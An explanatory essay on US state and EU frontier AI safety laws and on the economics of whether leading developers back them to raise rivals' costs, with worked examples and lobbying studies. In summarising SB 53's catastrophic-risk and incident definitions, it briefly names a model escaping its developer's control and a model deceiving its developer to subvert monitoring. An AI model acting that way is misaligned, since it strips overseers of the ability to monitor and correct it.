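# Frontier AI companies as defenders of safety rules that raise rivals' costs

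## The rules, the companies and the three questions

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that the United States has five to ten of them. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to assess the dangers of their models, publish how they manage those dangers and report serious incidents to a public authority.

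Companies usually resist rules that cost them money, and the leading AI developers have resisted some, but they have also asked for regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier models during a five-week period in the summer of 2026, and all three plans included outside scrutiny of models before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, starting with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries.

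Axios also noted, as a reason for suspicion, that these companies already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a certification process requires, while start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder. A company can benefit from a rule that costs its competitors more than it costs the company itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. If that is why these companies want rules, they might write them to protect their own market. They might also defend those rules against a later government that wanted to repeal them, and their wealth could help a safety law last longer.

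### What the rules require

The three state laws share nearly identical definitions and duties, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted, so California's law, SB 53, can represent all three except where they differ. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

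The central document is a *safety framework*, which the developer writes and publishes. It explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards follow, how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. SB 53 lists ten such subjects and requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each one, but leaves the substance to the company. New York's version requires a description "in detail". A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

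Developers must publish a *transparency report* with each new or substantially modified model. The basic version covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

*Incident reports* go to a state office and stay out of public records. They cover serious incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Large developers also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These are due every three months by default.

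California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. A developer may not silence or punish employees who work on these risks and report a specific danger or a violation, and a large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such section, but it requires large developers to register with the state and pay a share of the law's administrative costs, a duty that Illinois copied.

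Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, singled this out as the significant step beyond California and New York, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described it as a move away from relying on developers' own reports. Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor must determine whether the company has substantially complied with the law and with its own framework, but need not assess whether the framework is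 good or the model is safe.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies more broadly. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

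### Whom the rules cover, and from when

All the thresholds measure the computing power used in training by the number of operations, or single arithmetic steps. The state laws also consider company size, defining a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
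|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
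| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

In all three states the deadline shrinks to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's law was stricter at first. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment adopted California's revenue test, delayed enforcement to January 2027 and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. To prepare for enforcement, the state has opened a registration portal, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the California, New York and Illinois laws together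 a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

The state laws deliberately spare small companies. A frontier developer below the revenue line only has to publish the basic transparency report, report incidents, avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, respect the basic whistleblower protections. The civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers. Developers that train only smaller models have no duties under these laws. The laws therefore cannot do much direct harm to a start-up, though they may still affect a company just over the revenue line differently from one with a hundred times the revenue. The EU's rules have a compute threshold ten times lower and no revenue test, so they can reach smaller competitors.

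The thresholds may also become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that training compute is a poor proxy for danger, since newer models gain much of their ability from extra computing while they answer a question. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. They added that companies may have a reason to trim their models to stay just under such thresholds, and that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more and more companies that are nowhere near the frontier. They proposed covering companies rather than models, for instance by their annual spending on AI research. The state laws partly do this with the revenue test, but revenue and spending can differ, so a start-up with billions from investors and few customers would escape the heavier duties. California's Department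 of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, so the set of companies that bear the cost could change.

### What the largest developers already had

Companies had much of what the laws require in place before the laws existed. OpenAI published a system card, a document on a model's risks and tests, with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks. Companies supported these documents with teams that tested models for help with weapons or hacking, contracts with outside evaluators, and internal procedures for deciding on a release. These staff, tests, documents and reporting systems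 together make up a company's *compliance machinery*.

California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. New York's law contains almost the same wording. The California, New York and Illinois laws all accept a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information, so a company that already published one could comply largely by adding to it.

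The laws still impose costs on the leaders. Incident reporting, summaries of internal risks and the Illinois audit are recurring duties, whatever a company did before. The leaders also lose the freedom to drop a voluntary framework whenever they wish, because the statutory one exposes them to penalties and to the Attorney General's interpretation of their own promises. Their past spending on compliance systems implies only that supporting the laws costs them less than it otherwise would.

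### Capture, barriers to entry and policy feedback

Critics of the developers' proposals speak of *regulatory capture*, the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The term has two senses, which require different evidence.

One goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He treated regulation as something with a supply and a demand. The state can forbid, license, tax and subsidise, powers that no private firm has. When an industry gets the state to use those powers in its favour, each company gains a great deal, while the loss is spread thinly over customers, few of whom find it worthwhile to organise against it. Politicians receive votes and money in return. Stigler listed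 several favours that an industry might seek, including cash subsidies, price-fixing, measures against substitute products and control over the entry of new rivals. One of his cases was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which he thought the railways had influenced. For AI the relevant favour is control over entry, and the evidence would be how a law came about and whom it keeps out.

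The other sense concerns the agency that enforces the law. It may start out independent but come to share the outlook of the companies it supervises, because it depends on them for information, recruits from them, or hears from nobody else once public interest has faded. The political scientist Marver Bernstein described this decline in American regulatory commissions in 1955. An AI regulator would be vulnerable to it because the developers know far more about their models than any state office does. New York has tried to counter this with a new centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state office review the companies' frameworks, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported. There is little enforcement to judge so far, because California's law took effect only in January 2026 and New York's is not yet in force.

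In neither sense is a company's support enough to prove capture. The public has to lose by it.

A *barrier to entry* is a cost that a new firm must bear to compete and that established firms do not bear, or have already borne. The cost of writing a first safety framework fits this definition once the leaders have written theirs. A yearly audit fits less well, because every large developer pays for it every year. The audit can still favour larger companies, because its fee is a fixed compliance cost, one that does not grow with output and so takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

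*Policy feedback* is the way a law in force changes the interests and organisation of the people who later defend or attack it. Pensions are the usual example, because a pension scheme creates pensioners, who vote against cuts. A safety law might affect companies similarly. It leads them to hire compliance staff and buy tests, and it creates an auditing trade that would lose business if the law were repealed. A law can also have the opposite effect, when its costs lead companies to organise against it.

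### Three questions that need separate answers

Discussions of the developers' motives tend to mix up three questions: whether a company supports a rule (support), whether the rule serves the public (public benefit), and whether the company's support protects the rule when someone attacks it (durability).

The Illinois audit requirement shows how the answers to the three questions can differ. A developer might already pay outside evaluators while a smaller rival, also above the $500 million line, does not. The developer might then back the requirement partly because the expense would hit the rival harder. That would answer the question about support, but whether the public benefits doesn't depend on the developer's motive. The public gains if auditors catch companies that ignore their own safeguards, even if the developer backed the rule out of self-interest. If the frameworks are too vague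 for anyone to fail an audit, the rule adds expense and little safety.

Suppose Congress considers a federal law that would override the state laws (*preemption*) and would not require audits. The developer would lose a small advantage over its rival, but it may well welcome the change because it would save its own audit fee and follow one set of rules instead of several. SB 315 contains a partial safeguard, since it lets a developer comply by following a federal standard only if that standard requires equivalent audits. But a state's conditions cannot stop Congress from overriding the state's law, so the audit requirement would then depend on who was willing to defend it in Washington. A developer that sincerely supported the rule in Illinois might not defend it there.

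## When a firm gains from a rule that also costs it money

Whether a developer would defend a safety rule in Washington depends partly on how much it would profit from the rule. In the 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which a company profits from a rule that raises its own costs as well as its rivals'. They had power plants, cars and building codes in mind.

### The price has to rise by more than the company's own costs

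Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, divided an industry into two groups of companies, A and B, that sell the same product at a single market price, *p*. Group A produces *a* units and group B produces *b* units. The letter *r* stands for the strictness of a government rule, such as an emission limit or a safety standard. A stricter rule raises group B's costs and may also raise group A's.

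Group A's profit is its revenue minus its costs, or p × a − A(a, r), where A(a, r) means the total cost of producing a units under a rule of strictness r. Suppose the government tightens the rule slightly. Group A now pays more to make what it was already making. It also gets a higher price for it, because higher costs lead the industry to supply less. Group A's output may change too, but in a competitive market this adds almost nothing to its profit. Companies there expand until the last unit costs as much to make as it sells for, so one unit more or less makes no difference. Group A therefore gains if

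dp/dr > A_r/a

The left side, dp/dr, is the increase in the market price for a small increase in strictness. On the right side, A_r is the increase in group A's total cost from the same tightening, with its output held constant. Dividing A_r by a, group A's output, gives the increase in its average cost. If the tightening adds $200 to the cost of making 100 units, the price has to rise by more than $2 for group A to gain.

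How much the price rises depends on marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, and on how readily customers buy less. When both groups can expand their output equally easily, the formula is

dp/dr = ΔMC / (1 + ε_D/ε_S)

ΔMC is the industry's average increase in marginal cost, weighted by each group's market share. When the price rises, the elasticity of demand, ε_D, measures how strongly customers cut purchases, and the elasticity of supply, ε_S, measures how strongly producers expand output.

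Suppose group A has 60% of the market and group B has the rest, and the rule adds $2 to the cost of each of group A's units and $10 to each of group B's. The average added cost, weighted by market share, is $5.20. If customers buy the same amount at any price, the price rises by the full $5.20 and group A earns $3.20 more per unit. If customers respond to price as strongly as producers do, the price rises by $2.60 and group A gains 60 cents per unit. If customers respond twice as strongly as producers, the price rises by $1.73 and group A loses 27 cents per unit, even though the rule costs its rivals five times as much.

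The result doesn't require a dominant company. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) gives the example of taxi owners, who earn more when a city cuts its bus service as long as no new taxis appear, even if no single driver can influence fares. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) shows that a company large enough to set the price itself gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost. It can gain even if its rivals stay in business, because companies with higher costs tend to produce less and charge more. The paper also notes that one company may satisfy a regulation very cheaply while its competitors' costs rise sharply.

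A company must differ from its competitors in some way to gain from a rule at their expense. Without such a difference, the rule may simply reduce profits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to companies that build products on its model. It finds that audits and fines increase spending on safety but lower the profits from adopting AI. It leaves differences between the companies to future work.

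### Which rivals the rule has to reach

A rival's costs affect the price only if that rival supplies the units that are most expensive to make among those customers still buy. Suppose customers need 100 units whatever the price. A leader makes 60 of them for $5 each, a second company makes 25 for $7, and small companies make the last 15 for $10. The price is then $10, because the small companies would stop producing at anything less. A rule that adds $2 a unit to the second company's costs takes $50 from that company and gives the leader nothing, because the price stays at $10. If the rule adds $2 a unit to the small companies' costs instead, the price rises to $12 and the leader collects another $120. The small companies are no worse off, because the higher price covers their higher costs, so they have little reason to fight the rule.

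AI safety rules mostly impose fixed compliance costs. A yearly audit, for example, doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives an established rival no immediate reason to raise its prices. In a study of contracts that cut competitors off from their suppliers, Krattenmaker and Salop concluded that higher fixed costs for established rivals help a company only if some of those rivals leave the market or give up expanding in a growing one.

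Unlike an established company, a potential newcomer can avoid even the fixed costs by staying out of the market, so all the costs affect its decision to enter. Salop and colleagues called keeping out newcomers a "better buy" than burdening established competitors. Additional supply lowers the price equally whoever provides it, but an established company has already spent money it can't recover, so it has more to lose from a new rule and will fight it harder.

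*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) suggests how an incumbent could gain from a higher cost of entry. In its model, a developer chooses how open to make its technology, knowing that openness makes it easier for a second developer to enter. When entry is cheap, the first developer can't prevent it by limiting openness. At intermediate costs it can, and under certain conditions it does so and charges a monopoly fee. When entry is very expensive, the second developer stays out even if the first is completely open. The model doesn't include a safety law, but a law that added to the cost of entry would move a market toward the cases in which the second developer stays out.

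Rules can also discourage a smaller company from improving its product. Krattenmaker and Salop pointed out that a fixed cost that rises with quality works much like a marginal cost, because the company may settle for a slightly worse product and have to charge less for it. The compute thresholds in the AI laws could have this effect if companies scale down their models to stay below them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested they might.

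Raising rivals' costs doesn't help the leader if customers can easily do without the product, or buy from companies that the rule doesn't cover and that can expand to replace the lost supply. R Street, a think tank that favours private governance of AI, argues that fierce competition gives the leading developers their motive for seeking regulation. It cites the arrival of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, the five or six companies that have taken turns at the frontier with another ten close behind, and an 80% fall in quality-adjusted prices since 2023. Such competition makes protection more valuable, but a rule can protect the leaders only if it binds the companies putting pressure on them. If DeepSeek or an exempt start-up can keep cutting prices, the leaders pay to comply and still lose customers.

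### A worked example

Suppose five companies sell AI services. The leader has 60% of the market, a second company has 25%, and three small companies have 5% each. Each percentage point of market share is worth $10 million a year before fixed costs. A small company therefore makes $50 million, spends $35 million on fixed costs such as research and staff, and keeps $15 million as profit.

A new rule then requires every company to run safety tests and hire an auditor, which costs each one $20 million a year. That is about $330,000 per point of market share for the leader and $4 million per point for a small company. The three small companies would each lose $5 million a year under the rule, so they close. If the other two companies divide the 15 points in proportion to their size, the leader gets 60/85 of them, or about 10.6 points, worth $106 million a year. After paying for the tests and the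 audit, it is $86 million a year better off. The second company gets 4.4 points and is $24 million a year better off after the same expenses.

If lawmakers exempt the small companies, all three stay in business, nobody's share changes, and the leader loses $20 million a year.

The leader may already run most of the tests for its own reasons, so the rule adds only $5 million to its costs. It then gains $101 million if the small companies have to comply and loses $5 million if they don't.

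| Added cost to the leader | Small companies must comply | Small companies are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million a year | Gains $86 million | Loses $20 million |
| $5 million a year | Gains $101 million | Loses $5 million |

The price stays the same in this example. The leader gains by selling more, because each extra point of market share earns it $10 million, whereas the last unit sold in the competitive industry that Salop and colleagues described earned no profit. Krattenmaker and Salop also allowed for a company that uses its advantage to expand instead of raising its price.

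The leader's gain depends on how much the rule costs. If complying cost each company $14 million a year, the small companies would still earn $1 million each and might stay, in which case the leader would lose $14 million. At $50 million, the leader would still gain $56 million, but the second company would lose about $6 million and presumably oppose the rule. The gain also depends on where the small companies' customers go. If half of them stopped paying for AI or switched to free models, the leader's gain from the $20 million rule would shrink from $86 million to $33 million. If more than about four-fifths did, the leader would lose money from the rule.

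The example also favors the leader by assuming that the small companies close as soon as they make a loss. AI start-ups often lose money for years, and investors who expect rapid growth may cover compliance costs along with the other losses. A large technology company might also buy a weak start-up and make it a stronger competitor.

### What money already spent changes

In both columns of the table, the tests that the leader already runs are worth $15 million to it. They increase its gain in one column and reduce its loss in the other, but don't eliminate that loss. A company that already has the systems to comply with a rule gains less from repealing it, so it may not bother to oppose it. But it will want to defend the rule only if it also earns something from it, usually because the rule holds back a competitor.

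Repealing a safety law saves a company only its future compliance spending, such as the next audit, the incident reports and any tests that it would stop running without the law. The company can't recover what it spent on writing its first safety framework, whether or not the law survives. People who say that the leading developers will defend safety laws because they have already paid for compliance often overlook this. The tests could be the largest future cost. A leader that ran them only because the law required them would save the full $20 million a year from repeal, however much it had already spent.

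Some spending does give a company a motive to defend a rule. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) argues that governments tend to keep policies because beneficiaries respond to a policy in ways that increase what they would pay to keep it. A company might, for example, make an investment that earns money only while a rule is in force. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) describes one such investment, the oil company Unocal's research on cleaner gasoline. In June 1991, Unocal showed California's air regulator that fairly cheap changes to gasoline could reduce emissions. That November, the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with a patent Unocal had applied for but not disclosed. The standards made the patent far more valuable, and in 1995 Unocal announced that it would collect royalties from other refiners.

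A developer that sold testing services to other companies, or won government contracts because it held a required certificate, would have a similar interest in keeping a safety law. A team that only tests the developer's own models doesn't create this interest, because its work may be useful without the law and the company can continue it after repeal.

### Why a company with something to gain may hold back

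Even a company that would profit from a rule might leave the lobbying to others. In the worked example, the second company gains its $24 million whether or not it lobbies. Economists call this free-riding, and Salop and colleagues expected it to make groups spend less on a rule than the rule is worth to them. A leader with $86 million at stake would probably lobby alone. When several companies of similar size share the benefit, each has more reason to wait for the rest. AI may be closer to this case, since the United States has five to ten frontier developers. A trade association can solve this problem by splitting the cost among its members, and Krattenmaker and Salop mentioned associations as a way for established firms to impose licensing costs on their competitors.

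The losers also have trouble opposing the rule. The three small companies lose $45 million between them while the two larger ones gain $110 million, so the larger ones can outspend them on lobbying. Customers rarely organise, for the reason Stigler gave, and companies that don't exist yet can't lobby.

The need to outspend opponents also affects which rule a company asks for. Salop and colleagues compared a rule that brings group A 100 and costs group B 80 with one that brings group A 90 and costs group B 50. If group A only has to show that it could outspend group B, it prefers the first. If it has to spend as much as group B stands to lose, it prefers the second, which leaves it with 40 instead of 20. For the same reason, a leading company might accept a milder rule than it would like, or agree to spare the rivals who would fight hardest.

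Companies may also fear that complying well will lead regulators to set a stricter standard. Puller called this the ratchet effect and weighed it against the motive to raise rivals' costs. In his model, the regulator announces a standard and the companies invest in cheaper ways to meet it. The regulator may then change the standard after seeing the results, and the companies compete. An investment lowers a company's own compliance costs and can hurt its rivals if it leads the regulator to demand more. But the company also has to meet the stricter standard and pay for the research, and its rivals may copy what it finds.

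Puller calculated results for particular assumptions about costs and demand. A monopolist had no rivals to hurt, so it invested nothing unless the regulator could commit to a standard in advance. The rule then achieved 83% of the greatest possible welfare gain without a commitment and 98% with one. With two competing companies, the regulator achieved 99% even without a commitment, because each company risked the other investing and getting the standard raised against it. Investment fell as copying became easier, to a quarter of its level without spillovers when 60% of each company's advances spilled over to its competitor, and to zero at 80%. Puller warned that such results depend on the equations he chose, so the percentages don't carry over to AI.

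A developer probably has opposing motives when deciding whether to show that it can run a demanding test cheaply. Doing so gives lawmakers a reason to require the test from everyone, which may please the developer if its rivals would struggle, but worry it if the requirement might keep growing. The AI laws also require developers to publish their safety frameworks, which helps competitors copy the procedures, although they would still have to hire people to carry them out.

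The regulator in Puller's model also cares about competition. When one company had slightly higher compliance costs than the other, the regulator lowered the standard to keep the market competitive, and the lower-cost company had almost no reason to invest more. The lower-cost company invested heavily to raise the standard and drive out its rival only when the gap was large. If the gap grew larger still, the regulator abandoned the rule. The revenue test in the state AI laws is a similar concession to smaller companies, and it weakens the leading companies' commercial reason to support the laws.

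### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies rarely argue for a law by saying it would hurt their competitors. They have an easier time when other people want the same law for better reasons. In the 1970s, before he joined the Federal Trade Commission, the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations and tried to cut costly ones. Some industry representatives feared he would succeed, though he had expected businesses to welcome his efforts.

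*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) uses the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays to show how a business can gain from regulation. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they profited when their legal competitors closed for the day. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) argues that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it. The bootleggers help pay for the political effort, and they can rely on the Baptists to monitor enforcement.

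The two groups may still want different laws. A ban on drinking on Sundays would not have helped bootleggers, who wanted to limit competition and sell more alcohol. Yandle's main environmental example was the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the law. Producers of dirtier coal in the eastern United States did too, because cleaner western coal lost much of its advantage.

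R Street applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It adds that the companies may share the advocates' concerns but can still benefit from the rules. The comparison is imperfect because Sunday closing shut down the bootleggers' competitors and cost the bootleggers nothing, whereas a frontier developer pays to comply with the rules it supports, and its smallest competitors pay little or nothing under the state laws. The developers resemble bootleggers only if the rules burden rivals who matter to them, such as companies just over the revenue threshold.

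Yandle's theory also gives little help in predicting how long a law will last. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that the 1983 article leaves out voters, who can remove the politicians both groups have won over. A later review of the theory, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), found that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly from one administration to the next. A safety argument that persuades one government may therefore fail with its successor, and the companies would then have to defend the law without it or find another.

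Bootleggers can also come to oppose a rule they once supported. Yandle noted in 1983 that new technology can leave businesses stuck with rules that once protected them. His example was AT&T, whose telephone monopoly lost much of its value once microwave and satellite links created opportunities that regulation kept it from pursuing. AI methods change much faster than telephone networks did, so a developer might turn against a testing requirement that suited its earlier models.

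### What one would expect to see

Salop and colleagues offered their model as a way of testing whether companies wanted a rule for profit. If a rule couldn't plausibly raise competitors' costs and bring in more money, one can rule that explanation out. If it could, the explanation remains possible but unproven, because a rule can make some companies richer and still benefit the public. For AI developers, the reasoning leads to several predictions:

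- A company that wants a rule for its commercial advantage should want it to cover smaller rivals and newcomers. It should resist exemptions for them, and lose interest if lawmakers grant them.
- It should care about details more than principles. Yandle's signs of a bootlegger include stricter requirements for new businesses than for old ones, clauses that exempt whatever already exists, and standards that prescribe a particular technology. In AI, the equivalent might be a law that requires the testing method or the certificate that a leader already has.
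- The leading companies should disagree with one another. The largest has the most to gain, while a company just above the revenue line may lose, and so may one whose customers can easily switch to models outside the law.
- Companies should be wary of giving a regulator the power to tighten a standard later. The exception would be a company that expects to meet the stricter standard much more cheaply than its rivals.
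- When someone attacks a law that exempts small competitors, companies that already comply should stay fairly quiet, or accept a cheaper national law in its place. They should spend serious money on defending it only if repeal would help their competitors or destroy an investment that depends on the law.
- A company that does spend heavily to defend a law from which it gains no such advantage must have another reason. It may fear that a harsher law would follow, want to protect its reputation, or believe that the law makes people safer.

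## Statistical studies of who lobbies for regulation and who survives it

In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) asked whether large American companies favor rules that raise costs across their industry. They worked out companies' positions from over 20,000 lobbying reports and found that larger companies were more likely to support stricter regulation. In a summary for ProMarket, they wrote that a company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to do so than one at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. Their opening example is Philip Morris, which backed a 2009 tobacco law that smaller cigarette makers fought.

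In their theory, as in the example of the five AI companies, large companies gain from a rule that adds a fixed cost because it drives out smaller ones. A rule that raises every company's cost per unit by the same proportion has no such effect, because prices rise in step and no company gains an advantage. Salop and colleagues found that higher unit costs can also benefit a company, but they allowed costs to rise more for some companies than for others. The newer theory's focus on fixed costs suits AI testing and reporting duties, but its assumption that one rule binds companies of every size suits them less well.

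### From lobbying reports to positions

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby the US federal government to file reports naming the subject, but not the side they took. In an earlier draft, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) explained how they inferred the side. They began with about 2.3 million reports filed between 1999 and 2020. Of these, 431,606 mentioned at least one of 12 regulatory subjects, such as environmental law, food safety or technical standards for products, and 127,850 of those came from listed companies whose accounts they could look up.

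Searching for "support" and "oppose" would have produced many errors. One company wrote that it supported a Senate resolution, but the resolution disapproved of an Environmental Protection Agency finding on greenhouse gases, so the company probably wanted less regulation. Other reports contained the word "opposition" only because it was in the title of a resolution. Macedoni and Weinberger therefore read 3,086 reports themselves. They used 70% of these to train two text classifiers, programs that learn which words tend to go with which label, and tested them on the rest. One classifier was right 81% of the time and the other 86%. The table leaves out reports with no clear position.

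| | Support stricter rules | Oppose them | Share opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by hand | 1,434 | 387 | 21% |
| Classifier with 81% accuracy | 33,203 | 1,086 | 3% |
| Classifier with 86% accuracy | 32,265 | 1,152 | 3% |

Some of the drop in opposition, from 21% to 3%, may be real. The hand-read reports came from eight topics, including energy and air quality, which companies may fight over more than most. But the classifiers may also have missed opponents. Supporters outnumbered opponents almost four to one in the hand-read reports, and a classifier trained on such an uneven sample tends to choose the more common label in unclear cases. The method also largely ignores word order, which makes a sentence like the one about the Senate resolution hard to classify correctly. With errors in 14% to 19% of the test reports and opponents at only 3% of the total, even a slight bias in those errors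 could change the results substantially.

For the 2026 version, Macedoni and Weinberger used a smaller set of reports that mention specific regulatory costs and reached 86% to 87% accuracy. They also checked a separate sample by hand and found no systematic bias.

### How much difference size makes

In the 2024 draft, Macedoni and Weinberger compared companies in the same broad sector, year and lobbying topic. A company with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support regulation. When they gave more weight to companies that spent more on lobbying, the difference grew to between 1.2 and 1.4 points. A market share ten percentage points higher was associated with an increase of about 1.6 to 2.4 points in the likelihood of supporting regulation.

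None of these figures is close to the 12 points in the 2026 version. Holding capital constant may explain part of the gap, since big companies also tend to own a lot of capital, which is associated with less support for regulation. The change in the set of reports may explain more. Larger companies are friendlier to regulation in both versions, but the estimate changed so much between versions that it would be unwise to apply the 12 points to AI developers.

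Many of the "smaller" companies in these data are also very large. In the 2024 draft, the companies that opposed regulation had average sales of $18 billion to $21 billion a year, compared with $25 billion to $27 billion for those that supported it. The data include no private start-ups. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how a developer with $600 million in revenue would react to an audit requirement. Macedoni and Weinberger also sorted companies into only seven sectors, so many of the companies they compared weren't competitors.

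Company size had a larger effect on support for regulation in concentrated industries, as the theory predicted. Where many companies shared the market, sales made almost no difference. In an industry as concentrated as one with four equal companies, the estimates imply that a company with ten times another's sales would be about 4 percentage points more likely to support regulation. Size also mattered more in industries that already had many federal paperwork rules.

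Frontier AI has few developers, which should strengthen the effect, and the information sector was one of the two in which Macedoni and Weinberger found it. But size mattered less for companies whose products closely resembled their competitors', because they find it harder to win enough extra customers to recover the fixed cost. Many AI customers can switch between the leading models fairly easily. Size also mattered less for companies that make several products in the same supply chain. Google designs chips, runs data centers, trains models and sells products built on them, so a rule that made models more expensive might also hurt the rest of its business.

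### Other reasons to support a rule

A large company might support regulation to influence the details, advertise the quality of its products, or improve its reputation. Macedoni and Weinberger checked these explanations using companies' lobbying expenditure, research intensity, and ratings for environmental, social and governance performance. Each measure was sometimes associated with more support for regulation, but the link between size and support remained just as strong after accounting for these measures.

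These measures are indirect. A company can spend a lot on lobbying without asking for amendments, and it can do a lot of research without wanting to prove that its products are safe. The checks also leave out other motives that matter for AI, such as fear of a harsher law, a wish for one national rule, or a sincere belief that the product is dangerous.

Another difficulty is that the 12 subjects include intellectual property. A company with valuable patents has an obvious reason to want strong patent law, whatever it costs others to comply.

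Even a clear position in a lobbying report doesn't reveal the company's motive. The packaging company MeadWestvaco wrote that it "supports carbon neutrality", which is a popular position to take in a public document. ExxonMobil favored stricter rules in every case where Macedoni and Weinberger could determine its position, and it publicly backed a proposed federal rule on methane emissions. They pointed out that ExxonMobil would gain if smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply. But a desire for a better reputation on climate change could equally explain its lobbying.

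### Large companies with a lot of capital

Among companies of the same size, those with more physical capital, such as factories and machines, or heavier debts were more likely to oppose regulation. Macedoni and Weinberger gave the example of a chemical plant with billions invested in specialized equipment, whose owner faces a large bill if new rules require a redesign. The effect of physical capital came from companies in manufacturing and trade, and was weaker when a company could put its assets to other uses. Companies whose capital was mostly intangible, such as intellectual property, were more likely to support regulation.

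AI developers have both kinds of capital. They need very expensive data centers, but much of their value lies in their models and their researchers' knowledge. Despite the data centers, the finding gives little reason to expect developers to oppose testing and reporting rules. The chemical plant's owner objects because complying means rebuilding the plant, but none of the state AI laws requires a developer to rebuild a data center. Chips that ran one model can usually run another. Developers that rent their computing power don't own this capital at all, although long rental contracts can constrain them much as debt would.

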